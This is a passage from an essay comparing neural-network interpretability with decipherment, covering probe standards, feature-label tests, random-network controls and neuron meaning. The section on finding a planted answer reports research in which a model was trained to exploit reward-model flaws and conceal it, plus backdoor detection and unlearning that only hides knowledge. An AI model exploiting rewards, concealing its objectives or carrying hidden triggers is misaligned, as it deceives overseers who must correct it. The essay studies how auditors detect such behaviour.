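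Some philosophers deny that AI systems have beliefs at all. Chalmers avoids the dispute by allowing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This is reasonable for research, but the standard is so easy to meet that finding a goal is not informative by itself. Researchers also need to show how much of the system's behaviour that goal predicts.

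### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains why the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on language models. Economists offer people bets, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention radical interpretation, but think the models they discuss provide too little behaviour for it. This objection is weaker now that models have begun to work as agents on long tasks, though it is still hard to tell what such a model would count as a reward.

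They therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, a way the model marks statements as true or false and uses those marks to produce its output. They give four standards that a representation can meet to varying degrees. The failures in the last column are invented examples.

| Standard | Requirement | A representation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model can be expected to know | It marks "Paris is in Italy" as true |
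| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically | It marks both "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as true |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects | It works for geography but not for chemistry |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Researchers reverse it and nothing changes |

The first two standards resemble the principle of charity, and uniformity resembles the rule that a sign should keep its value from word to word. Some probes have already failed the coherence standard. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that seemed to separate true statements from false ones failed when "not" was inserted into the sentences. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples rather than truth itself.

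Accuracy has the same drawback as charity, because researchers who choose the representation that agrees best with the facts may miss a model's false beliefs. They could also mistake a record of what most people would say for one of what the model relies on, since the two agree on most questions. Researchers can use the standard of use to separate them by choosing a popular misconception, altering each representation in turn, and seeing which one changes the output.

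### Translating between agents

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), an early attempt at this kind of reading, explicitly treated it as translation. It studied pairs of AI agents that had learned to cooperate in simple games by sending each other lists of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars had to cross a junction without seeing each other. The agents coordinated well, but no one could tell whether their messages conveyed positions, intentions or something else.

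There was no bilingual, so the researchers matched messages by the beliefs they ought to produce. Two messages meant the same if a listener who knew how speakers used them would draw the same conclusion about the speaker's situation. For a message *z* and a possible translation *z′*, the difference is:

D = Σ p(x | z) log [ p(x | z) / p(x | z′) ]

Here p(x | z) is the probability that the speaker is in situation *x*, given the message. D is zero if the two messages support identical conclusions. In an invented example, an agent's message makes it 90% likely that the other car is at the junction:

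| Possible translation | Probability that the car is at the junction | D |
|---|---|---|
| "at the crossing" | 80% | 0.04 |
| "ok" | 50% | 0.37 |

The first phrase is the better translation, even if people say "ok" far more often. The actual method averaged D over the situations in which speakers would use both messages.

It used recordings of nearly 400 games in which people exchanged more than 2,000 messages. To test the translations, the researchers gave a listener a translated message and two situations, and asked which one the speaker had been in. In place of a human listener, they used a program that agreed with real people 77% of the time.

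| Method | Agent to human | Human to agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Phrase most often used in the same situations | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Phrase that supports the most similar beliefs | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Agents understood each other's messages 85% of the time, and people understood each other's 77% of the time. The belief method was better than the alternatives but not much better than guessing. It did well in simpler games, where the speaker had to identify a colour or a bird.

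Andreas and colleagues also considered defining meaning by what a message makes the listener do, but rejected this as the basis for translation. In their example, one language has a word for "hexagon" and another can say only that a shape has few sides or many. The listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. "Many" is the truer translation of "hexagon", but "few" happens to make the listener pull the right lever, so a translator judged by behaviour alone would choose "few". This is a problem for the proposal that a machine has learned to talk to animals if the animals respond correctly.

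The method works only because the researchers knew every situation that could arise in the game and could calculate how likely each message was in each one. No one has a comparable list of situations for a general language model.

### Does a label predict new activations?

Someone who labels a feature after seeing the texts that activate it has the same advantage as a decipherer who chooses sign values after seeing the pictures. Researchers therefore need to test the label on held-out texts.

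*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a network designed to have few neurons active at once. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, a language model read the texts that activated it most and wrote a description. The model then had to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, using only that description.

| Network | Average share sorted correctly |
|---|---|
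| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Ordinary network, smallest version | 0.565 |
| Ordinary network that predicts text equally well | 0.605 |
| Ordinary network of the same width | 0.667 |
| Sparse network | 0.866 |

The descriptions were right for about 17 of 20 examples for the sparse network and 11 for the smallest ordinary one. The comparison with a network of the same width shows that most of the improvement did not come from having more neurons.

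The test favoured strong activations because the researchers chose active examples in proportion to their strength. This matters because labels often describe only a feature's strongest responses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores fell significantly when the test used only random pieces of text, although features still did better than the alternatives. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that seemed to mean "God" but could also respond to any vaguely religious text, or text with no apparent connection to religion.

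In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire reported better results for individual neurons in an ordinary language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

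Random text provides an easy test of a neuron's description. The description "fires on sailing" will separate a passage about yachts from one about tax law, even if the neuron really responds to wind. High accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and its description is right for 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. Among 10,000 passages, the description will correctly predict 95 firings and wrongly predict 495, so about five out of six predicted firings will be false alarms.

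Two other tests by Tigges and colleagues are harder to pass with a vague description. In one, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations predicted from its description. In the range where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second result is like a native speaker accepting a new sentence composed by a linguist, but it shows only that the description covers one way to activate the neuron, and there could be others.

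### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A program that produced Tamil readings of Indus seals also produced Japanese ones, which showed that its Tamil readings proved little. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and checked whether the method still found features that a labeller could describe.

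They used Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a label for each feature. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked. Only some of the marked tokens had activated the feature, and the model used the label to judge which ones.

| Version of the network | Label scores in the largest model |
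|---|---|
| Normally trained | High |
| All weights replaced by random numbers of similar size | Close to the trained model |
| The same, but with the original number lists for tokens | Close to the trained model |
| The network before any training | Close to the trained model |
| Trained network that receives fresh random numbers in place of each token | Near chance |

A random network cannot have learned about bridges or sycophancy, but it still receives real text, and the same token always enters it as the same list of numbers. A feature can therefore respond to every occurrence of "Tuesday" and be correctly labelled "the word Tuesday". Scores collapsed in the last version, the only one that removed this regularity.

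Accurate labels therefore do not show that a network has learned a concept. As with Raghavendra's invented emblems, the score measured real order in the material but did not show where that order came from. The effect was weaker in small models, where random networks scored lower. Heap and colleagues mention a study of chess in which trained networks produced far better features than random ones, so the problem does not affect every subject equally.

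To find a measure that would reveal the difference, they calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low if the feature responds to only a few of them. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

The entropy measure helps only together with the label scores. The version that received random numbers had high entropy throughout, because its features responded to nothing in particular. A feature is more likely to reflect something learned if it responds to many different words and a short label still predicts when it does. Heap and colleagues conclude only that good average scores are insufficient evidence that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained networks, not that they find nothing real. *Sanity Checks for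 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares the method with random baselines.

### Two maps of one network

If two people decipher a script independently and get different sign values, at least one is wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten, interpretability researchers have had similar disagreements, with different teams reporting different results after mapping the features of the same AI.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random numbers each started from. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only about 30% of the features matched.

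That is more agreement than Raghavendra found between the six false keys for his emblems, but it is too little to treat the list of features as the network's own vocabulary. The other 70% need not be errors. One autoencoder might have a feature for cars while another has separate features for racing cars and family cars, and both could be accurate. But a researcher who finds no feature for deception in one autoencoder cannot conclude that the network has none, because another autoencoder might contain it.

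The same question arises for circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a task together. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list all the candidate explanations. They then applied the usual standards for accepting a circuit. Several different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

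Rival explanations of a network can agree on every output. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check that either only the first is on or only the second is on.

| Switches on | At least one on? | Both on? | First only? | Second only? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | No |
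| First | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The last column fits both methods, but the middle columns differ, so someone who can look inside the network may be able to tell which method it uses. This is ordinary underdetermination, which more evidence can reduce. Méloux and colleagues' result is more troubling because rival explanations survived even after the researchers looked inside. That is closer to Quine's indeterminacy, although stricter standards for what counts as an explanation might eliminate some of the rivals.

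### Finding a planted answer

Most tests of interpretation have no known right answer. In 1857, the examiners of the four cuneiform translations could only compare them with each other. AI researchers, however, can create a network with a hidden property they chose and see whether others find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model to exploit many of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know its objective then had three days to investigate the model.

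Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. They used methods including sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps. It is weaker evidence for reading activations, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained the planted documents. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. A fairer test of interpretability would give some teams the weights without the data. The teams also knew they were looking for something odd, and they all studied the same model, so their three successes are not independent cases.

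Anthropic's later work looks for planted behaviour in the network itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in models before and after further training that gave them hidden behaviours, including backdoors (responses to a secret trigger). They report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only questioned those models could easily have thought it was gone.

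### Matching the maps of two models

Programs that match word maps without a dictionary did well for English and Spanish but failed almost completely for English and Finnish. Rishi Jha and colleagues tried a related approach on embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). These models turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and different models produce quite different lists for the same text.

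The researchers gave their program lists from two models, with no pair made from the same text. The program learned to convert each kind of list into a shared form and then into the other kind. Training rewarded conversions that looked like genuine lists from the second model and that returned to the original when converted back. For the best pairs of models, the similarity between converted and correct lists was as high as 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match, and the program correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled texts.

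This success in matching by shape alone suggests that models with different designs arrange texts in similar ways. But the models had all learned from human writing, and each pair was tested on texts of the same kind, which is the condition under which the older word maps also worked best.

Matching two models does not by itself show what either one represents. A decipherer who found that two unread scripts had the same structure would still need to read one of them. Jha and colleagues could infer the content because they could produce one model's lists from known texts. They recovered information about private emails this way, so the result also matters to anyone who stores such lists and assumes no one else can read them.

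### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Researchers turned to features because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

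In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the older view, which he had helped to establish, was mostly a mistake. He now thinks that the famous neuron detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* explains that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Cammarata thinks that most other odd mixtures arise as a neuron's role spreads to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

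The published figures look like a dramatic reversal:

| Estimate | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata's project at OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% of neurons interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not understood |

The second row comes from the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The third counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that comparing the first and third rows is misleading because they measure different things. The first two rows at least concern the same model, but the standards and tools also changed between them.

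Cammarata's figure of 70%, from a sample of 500 neurons, has a sampling error of only about four percentage points. The definition of "one meaning" affects the figure much more, as Cammarata acknowledges. The figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one meaning or two. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely.

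Nanda's objection concerns the interpreter's freedom to choose a description after seeing the images. Almost any two things have something in common, so someone who has already seen cats and cars can search for a feature they share. "V shape" is better than an excuse because it predicts how the neuron will respond to other images. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The Dobermann is a useful case because a neuron for animal faces should have responded to it. A stronger test would fix the description first and let someone else choose the images, including hard cases.

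One of Cammarata's examples from a language model passes a stricter check. A neuron that fired mostly on "pr" also fired on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings from Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, they contained words with "pr". Base64 has fixed rules, so he could not have adjusted the decoding to get this result.

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

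This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. A neuron could have five unrelated functions in different contexts and never perform two at once, just as a speaker who says "bank" rarely means both a river's edge and a place to keep money. One of the neurons they describe, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated meanings by Chalmers's principle of information but only one by his principle of use. An automated description of what made it fire did not mention "John".

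Other researchers at Anthropic still described neurons as having mixed roles that depend on context. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson warn that even if every component had a clear meaning, the weights could contain strong connections between components that are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Someone who read only the weights would describe functions the network never performs. Like an etymology, a connection in the weights suggests an interpretation that must be tested against real texts.

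Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A reader who knows the usual meaning of each sign may still not know what an unusual combination of them means. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of their model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, so most of the small activations hardly matter on ordinary text. But a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on those small activations and barely affect the average error.

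### Experiments without a shared life

The position of someone reading a network differs from that of a decipherer or a whale biologist in several ways.

| | Linear B | Sperm whales | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New material on demand | No | Slowly | Yes, without limit |
| Change one thing and see what follows | No | By playback, with some risk to the animals | Yes, down to a single number |
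| Repeat from the same starting point | No | No | Yes |
| Way of life shared with the interpreter | A good deal | Some | Almost none |
| Does the material record a language? | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The first three rows mean that researchers can run controlled experiments. They can present the same prompt twice, alter one activation the second time, and attribute any difference to that change, as long as they also keep the random choice of words the same. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last. It therefore won't tire from earlier questions or try to be consistent with earlier answers, as a fieldworker's informant may.

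Interventions can also mislead. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model talked about the bridge constantly. That shows the effect of extreme amplification, but the feature's ordinary role might be subtler, since other bridges could also activate it. A useful control is to amplify a random direction by the same amount and see how strange the output becomes.

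The last two rows are less favourable. Ventris could assume that the people of Pylos counted their pots and owned horses. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models share no evolutionary or cultural history with their interpreters and are built differently from a human brain. Grandy's principle of humanity, by which an interpreter considers what anyone would believe in the speaker's position, gives little guidance when the "position" is a list of several thousand numbers.

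Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes it more likely that some of their internal states correspond to human concepts. Many of the labels that predict well are evidence that they do. But the same training biases the labels toward familiar concepts, because the labeller is usually another language model and can offer only descriptions that people might write. If a network had a useful concept with no human name, the labeller would probably choose the nearest familiar one, and that label might predict well enough that nobody would notice the error.

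It is also unclear whether activations resemble sentences. A script has signs in an order, and a reader who knows the signs and the grammar can work out a new text. In a network, a hundred features may be active at once with no indication of how they relate, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could produce much the same list of features. The work on linking names to countries suggests that networks do keep track of such relations, at least in simple cases. Someone trying to read a network may therefore need a map of how features connect more than a list of what each one means, and could test the map by predicting the effect of cutting a particular connection.
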